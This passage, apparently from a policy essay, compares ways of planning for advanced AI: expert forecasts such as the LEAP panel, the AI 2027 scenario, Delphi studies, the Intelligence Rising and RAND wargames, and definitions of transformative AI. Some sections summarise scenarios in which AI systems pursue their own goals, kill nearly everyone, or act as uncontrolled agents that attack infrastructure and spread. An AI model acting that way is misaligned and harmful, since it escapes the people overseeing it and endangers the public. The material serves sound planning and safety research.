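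Probabilities also limit how much precaution can be justified. Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument for planning around early AGI, that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. They object that, taken to extremes, this argument can justify almost any level of spending, since a possible catastrophe can be cited in defense of every additional measure. With a probability, planners can rule some measures out. A safeguard that costs £10 million and would prevent £500 million of damage is worth buying only if the chance of needing it is above 2 percent.

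### Where the weights could come from

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine forecasts, runs the largest regular effort to make numerical predictions about AI's future. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its panel, known as LEAP. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. A sample of the public also answers the questions. The institute asks new questions in waves and repeats some to see how opinions change.

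One question in the first wave resembles a set of scenarios, describing slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow version, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid version, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Respondents know that none of the three descriptions will fit exactly, so the question is which will fit best. "Rapid" therefore also covers anything faster.

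The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that experts gave the slow scenario a 28 percent chance. A reader objected in a comment that this misdescribed the answers. The question's wording supports the objection, because experts had to estimate what percentage of panellists will choose each description at the end of 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a more precise, reworded summary, which says that the average expert expects 28 percent of panellists to pick slow progress and 23 percent to pick rapid progress. That leaves 49 percent for moderate progress.

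The difference is easy to miss because experts with very different forecasts can give the same answer. One expert may answer "23 percent" because they see a 23 percent chance of rapid progress so obvious that every panellist will recognise it. Another may give the same answer because they are certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid.

This could change the labour ministry's decision. If the ministry reads the panel's figures as probabilities and matches them loosely to its own three futures, the staged scheme scores 5.77 points and the fixed scheme 5.52. If the true chance of acceleration is half as large, and the other half is added to the chance of steady progress, the fixed scheme scores 5.98 and the staged scheme 5.89. The fixed scheme scores higher when the chance of acceleration is below about 15 percent.

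The panel's later questions are better suited to the purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, in which experts gave the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median answer was 80 percent. As before, the panel decides whether the event has happened, since no instrument can measure it, but this time the answer is a probability.

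In the same wave, respondents forecast how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, a technology of the century such as electricity, 24 percent to level 9, a technology of the millennium such as agriculture, and 11 percent to level 10, which Silver compares to the rise of humans. They gave the remaining 30 percent to lower levels. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A ministry can rerun its calculation each time such figures change, whereas scenarios without probabilities give it no comparable signal.

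Murphy and colleagues found that the experts' uncertainty about their own answers and their disagreement with one another each accounted for about half of the total variation. In 2025, the panel estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60 percent, but a quarter of the experts said 81 percent or more and another quarter said 30 percent or less. A ministry that uses only the median would miss this disagreement, so it should test its choice against the estimates of both groups.

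Some of the shorter-term forecasts already look too cautious. In the eighth wave, the median expert expected the longest 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. METR reported one of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. A good record on such questions also wouldn't prove much about how well experts can forecast AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from other people's.

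### One future in detail

Some forecasters think that even good probabilities aren't enough, because they leave out how one event leads to the next. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It describes how a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research. China steals one of the company's models. By the autumn of 2027 OpenBrain's systems are far ahead of its researchers and show signs of having their own goals. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems that people can control.

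Five background forecasts support the story, covering computing power, when AI will outperform the best programmers, how fast progress will be after that, the goals of AI systems, and security at AI companies. The forecast about programmers draws partly on the trend in METR's time horizons. The authors wrote the story forwards, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and then asking what would follow from it. When they reached the end, they discarded the draft and started again. They say they had no particular ending in mind, and they wrote the more hopeful one afterwards. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers, including dozens of specialists in AI and its governance.

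Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare their work to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody expects a war to follow the script. They argue that describing the whole course of events makes people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss. To write that a company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer in a given month, and not just that AI research speeds up in 2027, an author has to find out whether the company would have enough chips and electricity, and what its human programmers would do all day. If the answers don't fit together, the mistake is visible, whereas it could go unnoticed indefinitely in a scenario that only gives capability a score of 5.

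Dates also let readers judge the authors later, and the authors encouraged critics to publish rival accounts for the same reason. People have already begun comparing the scenario with events.

The main objection to such a story is that each added step makes the whole less likely to come true. If a story needs five independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. *AI 2027* has far more than five steps, and few of them have a chance as high as 80 percent.

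Detail also makes a story more convincing, which makes the problem worse. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its scenario included the first group's event and so could not be more likely. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. A minister who reads a well-written account of 2027 could overestimate its probability in the same way.

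Part of the reply is that the steps are not independent. If AI systems take over programming, they are much more likely to speed up AI research. If the first step has an 80 percent chance, and each of the four later steps has a 95 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 65 percent chance. In general, if five events each have an 80 percent chance, the chance that all five happen can be anywhere from zero to 80 percent, depending on how they are related. The 33 percent figure is right only if the steps are independent, or if 80 percent is already the chance of each step given all the steps before it.

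Kokotajlo gave a more basic reply in 2021, when he introduced an earlier scenario of the same kind. He claimed only that he knew of no other story that was equally detailed and clearly more plausible. Every detailed account of the future is improbable, including the correct one, so the fair comparison is with other detailed accounts. *AI 2027* also explained that 2027 was the single year its writers thought most likely, and that their median estimates for AGI were somewhat later. The most likely year often falls before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, just as the most common income in a country is usually below the median.

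This is a good defence of writing the story, but it doesn't give a ministry enough reason to act on it. A story can be more plausible than any other and still have a probability close to zero. The retraining budget depends on the chance that many junior office jobs disappear, and that could happen in thousands of different stories, most of which nobody will write. Both endings of *AI 2027* also assume the same rapid progress, so a ministry that tested its plans only against them wouldn't learn how those plans would fare in a slowdown.

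The dates in such a scenario deserve less trust than the order of events. According to Sarma and colleagues, Kokotajlo moved his estimate from around 2027 to around 2030 during 2025. A planner can also move the dates and still use the sequence to choose triggers, such as the point when AI systems do most of a developer's programming.

Publishing a vivid forecast may also affect what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was growing steadily. Chip companies adopted it as a schedule because they expected their competitors to keep to it. A story in which two countries race to build AI could encourage a race in the same way, or could alarm governments enough to prevent one. Either effect would make it harder to judge afterwards whether the forecast was right.

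### Attempts to combine the two

A planner can avoid the conjunction problem by asking about outcomes that many stories share. *Forecasting Transformative AI* did this in a survey at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, with 164 complete responses. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) described five levels of automation, which they called scenarios. They avoided terms such as AGI and asked what share of all paid tasks AI could perform at least as well as a typical person. For the higher levels, they distinguished between many specialised systems working together and a single, broadly capable system.

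For each level, respondents estimated the number of years until the chance of reaching it would be 10, 50 and 90 percent. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers to get a probability for every year in between. The table shows the median answers, in years from 2018.

| Share of paid tasks AI could do | 10 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
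| 50 percent, many systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90 percent, many systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 percent, one system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99 percent, many systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99 percent, one system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Probabilities make sense for these levels because the levels are thresholds. A world in which AI can do 99 percent of tasks has already passed 90 percent, whereas the UK scenarios overlap in ways that nobody can separate. A ministry could learn from the survey, for example, that in 2018 the typical respondent thought there was an even chance that AI would be able to do half of all paid tasks by 2028. Here too, the averages hide disagreement. People at the conference on human-level AI expected the changes sooner than those at the two general conferences, and 15 respondents gave at least one answer so far in the future that the researchers counted it as "never".

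But the five levels are hardly scenarios, because they leave out who owns the systems, whether those systems are secure, and whether employers use them. These are the differences between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy in the UK set.

Gruetzemacher's other proposals keep more narrative detail. In 2009, 13 specialists met to draw a roadmap to human-level AI. Each tended to favour the route that matched his or her own research, and they produced a loose set of milestones instead. In *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) recommend scenario mapping for a new attempt. A scenario map is a network in which each point is a scenario and each arrow means that one scenario helps to cause another. The map can include all the routes, so participants don't have to choose one. In one version, about 20 people spend several days in workshops and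 typically produce 30 to 50 small scenarios, compared with two to eight in conventional planning.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest combining such maps with the Delphi technique, which RAND developed for forecasting. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately and anonymously. An organiser sends them a summary of the answers, and they answer again. Anonymity lets people change their minds without embarrassment and stops the most senior person from deciding the group's answer.

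In an invented example of this combination, the map has one arrow, from "AI writes most commercial software" to "employers cut junior office jobs by half". After two rounds, the experts put the first event at 70 percent. They think the job cuts have a 50 percent chance if it happens and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The scenario in which both events happen has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent. The total chance of the job cuts is 35 percent plus 0.3 × 0.1, or 38 percent, which is the figure needed to set the retraining budget. With 40 scenarios and several arrows into each, the experts would have to estimate hundreds of these conditional probabilities, and their answers would get worse as they tired.

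Specialists liked the general idea. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used a Delphi study to decide what research on AI forecasting should come first. Of 32 experts invited, 15 answered four open questions, and 12 of these then rated the resulting list for importance and feasibility on a scale from 1 to 5. Methods that combine statistics with human judgement scored highest of any method for importance, at 4.52. Delphi scored 3.69, scenario analysis 3.59 and forecasting tournaments 2.99. Only a handful of people rated each method, so small differences between scores mean little. The paper also acknowledged that nobody had yet shown Gruetzemacher's own combined framework working in practice.

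LEAP now uses a simpler method, which takes scenarios as given and asks for forecasts within each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the tenth wave, from June and July 2026. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, but 500,000 if it is rapid. The experts expected advanced economies, which have grown by about 2 percent a year, to grow by 5 percent in 2050 after rapid progress. They expected average life satisfaction around the world to stay almost flat at either speed. The ninth wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, used the same method for catastrophes and cybercrime. A department can use forecasts like these to see whether the speed of AI progress matters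 for its work, before anyone argues about how fast AI will progress.

Conditional questions can also help a government judge how much a trigger matters. In a pilot with the same institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI had matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the probability that AI progress would then become more than three times as fast. With such an estimate, a government would know in advance how seriously to take an evaluation showing that AI had reached that level.

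Sarma and colleagues would go further and make the conditions depend on policy. They advise planners to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to examine, and not to optimise around a single date. They consider specific dates for AGI and estimates of its economic impact much weaker signals than trends in computing power and investment. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible and its consequences would be severe. Planners must still roughly judge the likelihood, since no ministry prepares for every possible disaster, but they need to know only that the chance is large enough to justify a plan.

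They also explain why officials often ignore forecasts. A minister who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance still knows little about whether anything she does would change that. They therefore want questions about how the outcome would differ under different investments, strategies or diplomatic choices. The labour ministry might ask for the chance that most redundant office workers are still unemployed after a year, with and without the staged scheme, in each of its three futures. Officials could use the answers to replace the payoffs they had guessed, but they couldn't use an estimate of AGI's arrival date that way.

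Such questions need careful wording. Governments tend to start retraining schemes when they expect trouble, so a forecaster told that the scheme exists may conclude that many redundancies are coming and give a gloomier answer, even if she thinks the scheme works. The ministry can prevent this by telling forecasters to assume that a coin toss decided whether the scheme went ahead.

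## The case for role-play and policy games

Some researchers prefer games to written scenarios, because the author of a scenario decides what everybody does. Forecasts have the same limitation. A forecaster can toss a coin to settle whether a ministry's retraining scheme goes ahead, but still has to guess how employers, unions and AI companies will react to it. In a game, different people make the decisions of different governments and companies, and each has to deal with what the others do.

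The tax authority from the earlier example might find a weakness in its plan by playing a game. In its scenario, the foreign supplier triples its price, and the authority protects itself by keeping sixty people who understand the old code. Suppose someone plays the supplier and tries to win. She notices that only the sixty programmers stop her from raising the price, so she offers them jobs at twice their salary and raises the price once they have left. The plan passed its stress test only because the scenario's author didn't have the supplier respond to it.

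*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) recounts that armed forces have long used such games, and that strategists were applying them to nuclear catastrophes by the 1960s. In the simplest kind, which takes an hour or two, players say what they would do in a given situation, and their answers have no consequences. In a full-scale wargame, the players' actions change the situation, and a team of adjudicators decides how. These games can last a week and take a year to prepare. The best-known AI games are tabletop exercises, which fall between the two in length and cost.

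### Avin's argument for realistic role-play

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Shahar Avin (2024) compares ways of exploring the future of AI and finds weaknesses in all of them. Novels and films have to entertain, so they tend towards extremes, and they tend to give AI a body because a robot is easier to show than an algorithm. Books by experts in a single discipline are better argued, but their predictions tend to be inaccurate, and disagreement between experts can leave readers unable to act. Surveys record what people think but not why. Trends in data can change or end.

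Most of these methods also leave the audience passive. A role-play can draw on trends and expert arguments, bring several disciplines into one room, and make people act on what they have heard. Avin wants such games to be realistic and based on data, because hobbyists' games about AI may have the same faults as fiction. He also wants them open to people outside the research community, since AI will affect those people too.

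Avin thinks that no method beats all the others, and that role-play has received too little attention. He acknowledges that gaps in the players' knowledge can slow or derail a session, and that the outcome depends heavily on the facilitator's skill. He argues mostly from the flaws of the alternatives, so his case would be stronger with evidence that players learn something true. He later helped to build a game that might provide such evidence.

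### How Intelligence Rising works

The game Intelligence Rising grew out of free-form role-play at Oxford and Cambridge in 2017. Teams of two or three people play the governments of the United States and China and technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. A game takes four to five hours on average, and each turn represents two years.

In each turn the teams negotiate, then choose their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. Each team must divide up its AI research effort and may take two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, such as offering more visas to researchers, blockading Taiwan or bribing a rival's staff. With only two actions per turn, a government has to leave most of its problems alone. Teams can spend their research effort on safety or on moving along a "technology tree", which sets out which technologies must be invented before others.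 The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", the game's term for systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

The facilitator resolves all the moves together, using judgement, dice and a running score of each team's budget, military strength, cyber power and "soft power", or influence. If the Chinese government tries to steal Alphabet's research, the facilitator considers both sides' cyber power. Alphabet and the US government can pool theirs in defence, but the attack may still succeed on a lucky roll. Teams can also make secret moves, which the facilitator resolves privately. Microsoft's players might publicly sign a treaty against advanced research while secretly continuing the research.

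New AI products also bring problems such as disinformation, which lower global stability if nobody deals with them. A team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. They asked what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies recur, and how running the games had changed the facilitators' own views. The three facilitators each listed their answers separately, then met to group them in a session led by a colleague who had not run any games. They could consult forms completed after play to refresh their memories, but only for 17 of the 43 games.

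Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38. Most of these groups were university classes, training courses, student groups or think tanks, but four games were for AI companies and two were for insurers. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

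In these games, the companies almost always race to advance when research is public. They spend much of their time persuading governments that safety matters but leave their own safety work until late. Governments generally back their own companies, and China's government and companies often act as one team. Near the end, the side that is behind often attacks the leader to stop it from finishing, usually through computer networks but sometimes with troops and, in a few games, nuclear weapons.

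Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and when one did, somebody usually broke it. In almost every game, at least one team campaigned for AI safety. But no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, and the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all the games. The games that went well generally involved cooperation between states, and often a pause in development well before the last turn.

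International relations experts would expect many of these patterns, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge, but a few are less obvious. One side often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so a theft in the final turn could change which side was ahead. Building up cyber power was more destabilising than building up weapons, perhaps because teams could hide it. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn, which is dangerous because a single unsafe system can lead to a bad ending for everyone. If three teams each had an 80 percent chance of building a safe system, and the chances were independent, all three systems would be safe only 51 percent of the time.

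The facilitators drew five messages for policymakers from all this. The first two are that AI poses risks to whole societies and that it can destabilise them well before the most advanced systems arrive. The third is that a few companies and the states that govern them hold most of the power over its development. The fourth is that governments will keep dealing with the effects of the previous generation of AI unless they slow progress or invest in anticipating it. The fifth is that cooperation is necessary and very hard. They recommend binding agreements with technical verification, and they want governments to study the nationalisation of AI companies before a crisis, rather than improvise it during one.

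Their own views changed too. They became more worried that a country losing the race would start a war. They became more willing to accept China reaching the most advanced AI first, as long as an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, because they thought a global catastrophe would be far worse.

### RAND's exercises with one side of the table

RAND runs a shorter kind of game called Day After AGI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, explain the reasoning behind it. AGI could have enormous effects, but their form is so uncertain that the US government will probably make much of its policy in response to crises. The government can use the game to rehearse those crises and find out what it lacks.

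An exercise lasts two hours, needs no preparation and has between ten and sixteen players. In the usual version, they play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs the players, who discuss what the events mean, consider options prepared by their fictional staff and recommend a course of action. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process. Note-takers record which judgements the players' decisions depended on, which capabilities they wanted and which plans they wished somebody had written.

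*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one such crisis. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

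Players first had to judge whether either claim was technically credible. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and they identified ways to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about what the United States would lose if China developed AGI first, and wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first country to do so would keep its lead. Players who worried most about falling behind recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

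Predd and colleagues also found that each recommendation depended on how much time the player thought the government had to act, which in turn depended on how the player defined AGI. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require the government to cut short its normal procedures.

For example, some people define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. An official who uses that definition might respond to the company's announcement by ordering several months of tests, since a system that merely matches people would take time to change the balance of power. Other definitions emphasise the ability to become superhuman very quickly. An official who uses one of those may believe that she has only days, and that testing would use them up. The two officials could argue for two hours about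 whether to confront China without noticing that they disagree about what the company has built.

The finding doesn't prove that a shared definition would have led the players to agree. They brought their own definitions, so somebody who already favoured a hard line against China may have preferred the definition that justified it. Sarma and colleagues noted in their review of forecasts that people disagree about timing and danger even when they use the same definition. RAND could separate the two effects by randomly assigning half of the groups one written definition and the other half another.

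The Robot Insurgency exercises, which RAND ran four times, required a different judgement. A cyberattack through vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading. If China was responsible, players wanted to move forces to deter it near Taiwan, but if the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to contain them. The government could hardly do both, so players looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Similar reasoning lies behind the ministry's staged retraining scheme.

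RAND has used the format widely. Rich Girven, who works on the programme, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), applies the format to biological threats and proposes better disease surveillance and early warning.

Officials outside the United States have also taken part. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed these exercises together. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, held a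 full-day scenario exercise with the think tank CIGI in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

### How much of the story is in the rules

A storyline that recurs in a game may reflect how people behave, or it may come from the game's rules. Several of the patterns in Intelligence Rising have an obvious source in its design.

| What tends to happen | What the rules do |
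|---|---|
| Governments react too late | Companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act first |
| Somebody breaks an agreement | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it wants to defect |
| US elections disrupt long-term plans | An election takes place every two turns, and dice help to decide it |
| The US government rarely nationalises AI companies outright | The attempt has to pass extra checks, such as opposition in Congress |

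These rules may well be realistic, since American presidents do face elections every four years. But if the rules make governments lag behind companies, we learn little about governments from seeing them lag in the game. The players could still have acted early, so their failure to do so is some evidence, though much weaker than 43 repetitions might suggest.

The ending creates a similar problem. Players who know they are in the last turn have almost nothing to lose, whereas a real government that breaks a treaty has to live with its neighbours afterwards. The players' refusal to delay deployment may partly reflect a wish to see how the story ends. Even if all 43 games had been independent and had ended in refusal, the results would only show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 7 percent of such games end in a delay, not how often a real company would delay.

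The three facilitators also helped to design the game, ran it, judged the moves and co-wrote the study. They shared lessons with one another throughout, so their agreement doesn't count as three independent observations. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors acknowledge all of this. They also made AI progress in the game faster than they expected, so that players would leave thinking it might be fast. They report that playing made the idea of transformative AI seem normal to participants. A vivid game could have that effect whether or not the idea was correct, just as the invasion of Poland made a diplomatic break seem more likely to Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

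The choice of players matters most for the findings about China. Most groups found the game by word of mouth, and the participants were mainly young, educated Europeans and North Americans. When they play, China generally acts more predictably than the United States and takes AI safety at least as seriously. The facilitators noticed that players were more comfortable in Western roles, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. The portrayal of China is therefore a poor reason to worry less about China winning the race.

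RAND's players are often closer to the people they portray. Of the 50 participants in the Robot Insurgency exercises, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts. One group consisted of 11 officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts.

None of these studies compares players with similar people who did something else. A fair test would randomly assign half of forty officials to play through a crisis and the other half to spend two hours with a written account of it. Assessors who didn't know which group an official came from could then judge how each handled a different crisis. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors describe their account of what players learned as the facilitators' impressions, and say that a separate project is using surveys and interviews to study the effects more rigorously.

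### What the practitioners reply

Practitioners answer that critics judge games by the wrong purpose. Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as preparedness rather than prediction, and Smith and colleagues use them to identify questions, missing capabilities and missing plans. This is a good reply because people can check many of those findings outside the game. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercises thought the US government had little ability to shut down selected robots and vehicles without shutting down all of them. An official could ask the relevant agencies whether that was true, and the answer would not depend on how realistic the game's rogue agents were.

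Deciding what to do about the gaps is harder. People asked in a crisis what they wish they had will nearly always think of something, and they give up nothing by wishing for it. With nine scenarios, a government could end up with nine wish lists and no probabilities from the games to help it choose between them.

Smith and his co-authors address the selection of players by running the same scenario many times with different groups. They invite officials from a range of agencies, including some with no technical background, because a real crisis would probably involve a similar mix. One group's preoccupations are therefore less likely to determine the list of gaps. But everyone plays for the same fictional government, and RAND writes both turns in advance, so no opponent can exploit the players' plan as the supplier exploited the tax authority's.

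Intelligence Rising does have opposing teams, and its designers defend keeping their number small. They argue that a few companies and two governments hold most of the power over advanced AI, and report that in early versions other teams had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. However, that result came from their own rules, and they concede they overlooked the importance of start-ups when designing the game. They also say the game's deliberately rapid technological progress was surprisingly close to events up to 2024.

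They would like other teams to develop and run their own AI games so that the results can be compared. If games by designers with different views, run with different facilitators and players, kept producing the same race and broken agreements, the pattern would be much harder to attribute to the rules. An easier first step would be to change one rule at a time within Intelligence Rising, for example by running twenty games in which the facilitator asks treaty parties whether they want to defect, and twenty in which players have to think of it themselves.

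## The case for defining advanced AI by its effect on society

In RAND's exercise about the race to AGI, two officials could disagree about how fast to act because each pictured a different system. Defining advanced AI by the size of its effect on society is one way to avoid this. A minister needs to know whether a system could shift the balance of power or put half her country's clerks out of work, and this definition lets her ask that directly, without first settling whether the system matches people at every intellectual task.

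"Transformative AI" is the best-known term of this kind. The AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* page contrasts it with AGI and superintelligence, which refer to what a system can do.

The main argument for such a term is that AI could change society enormously while remaining bad at many things people find easy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes a system that could read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments, which might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. Another system might only interpret surveillance data, removing the need for thousands of officers to watch and listen. Neither system would have to hold a conversation or load a dishwasher, so a government waiting for AGI could miss both.

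### Four definitions and what they leave open

Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. When choosing causes to fund, he asked how large an effect each could have in the most extreme case. He thought that AI, unlike most causes, could reasonably be compared with the largest changes in history, which is why his definition uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions as its threshold.

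He acknowledged that this leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
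- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The conditions about science and surveillance still require someone to compare a change with the industrial revolution. The condition about jobs avoids that comparison, but only by describing what AI could do, so a system could meet it on the day its developer finished testing, before any employer had bought it. Karnofsky accepted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the broad one.

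Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, many taking the term to mean something much smaller. He suspected that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was partly to blame. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the original industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or what people call the second and third industrial revolutions. A fourth in that series would therefore fall well short of what Karnofsky meant.

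Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set a lower threshold, defining transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He noticed that people used the term for everything from the routine reorganisation of industries to changes as large as the adoption of farming, and he placed his definition between these extremes. A wider definition would let researchers learn from the many people who study AI's ordinary effects, but he worried that it could distract them from the largest ones. He did not say how to recognise a radical change. For example, if AI helped a general seize power in one small country, the change in power would be radical for its citizens but for almost nobody else.

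In the same year, Horowitz (2018) used the term differently in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He placed AI on a scale from programs that do one narrow task to superintelligence, with transformative AI in the middle, perhaps nearer the upper end. He cited a talk by Dafoe, but defined the term by ability and didn't mention society. Today's language models would qualify, even if nobody used them, because they do far more than one task and are not superintelligent.

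The last of the four comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, begin by claiming that advances in AI could affect nearly all aspects of society, including work, transport, health care, education and national security. That describes how widely the effects could spread, but not how large they would be. To get a date from the public, they asked instead about high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median respondent thought there was a 54 percent chance of it by 2028. Asking when AI will affect nearly all aspects of society wouldn't have worked as well, because respondents need an event they can imagine happening in a particular year.

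### Three levels of change

Ross Gruetzemacher, who studies technology forecasting, and the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone compared these four uses. They concluded that the term was useful but covered too much, from changes already under way to an unprecedented break in human history. They proposed keeping the focus on society and dividing the term into levels.

Their framework starts with changes that are practically irreversible, meaning that society could undo them in principle but not in practice. Electrification is one example. A country could in theory switch off its electricity grid for good, but it won't, because its hospitals, water supply and food shops depend on it. A craze for a photo app, by contrast, may reach a billion people without causing any lasting change.

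Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone then grade irreversible changes by breadth (how much of society they affect) and extremity (how far they depart from what came before). This gives three levels, each with a historical comparison.

| Level | Breadth | Extremity | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One part of society | Large within that part | Nuclear weapons in warfare |
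| Transformative AI | All of society | Large | Electricity |
| Radically transformative AI | All of society | Fundamental and unprecedented | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The framework changed between the first draft in 2019 and the 2022 version in the journal *Futures*. The draft had only the upper two levels and graded changes by three qualities: generality, fundamentality and extremity.

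The middle level depends on the economic concept of a general purpose technology, which spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own small motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along a drive shaft. That required new buildings and years of trial and error, which helps explain why productivity gains trailed electrification by decades.

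Horowitz puts AI in the same class because he thinks it is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile. Dafoe (2022) agrees about the coming years, and expects AI as a general purpose technology to bring changes that are broad, deep and hard to foresee. But he thinks that over the coming decades AI could transform society more than the industrial revolution did. The effects he describes for these two periods correspond roughly to the framework's upper two levels.

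However, we can't infer the level of change from the type of technology. Steam power and electricity were both general purpose technologies, but steam power belongs with the industrial revolution at the top of the table, while electricity is in the middle. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone left it to future historical research to explain why steam led to change on a different scale.

### Sorting three uses of AI

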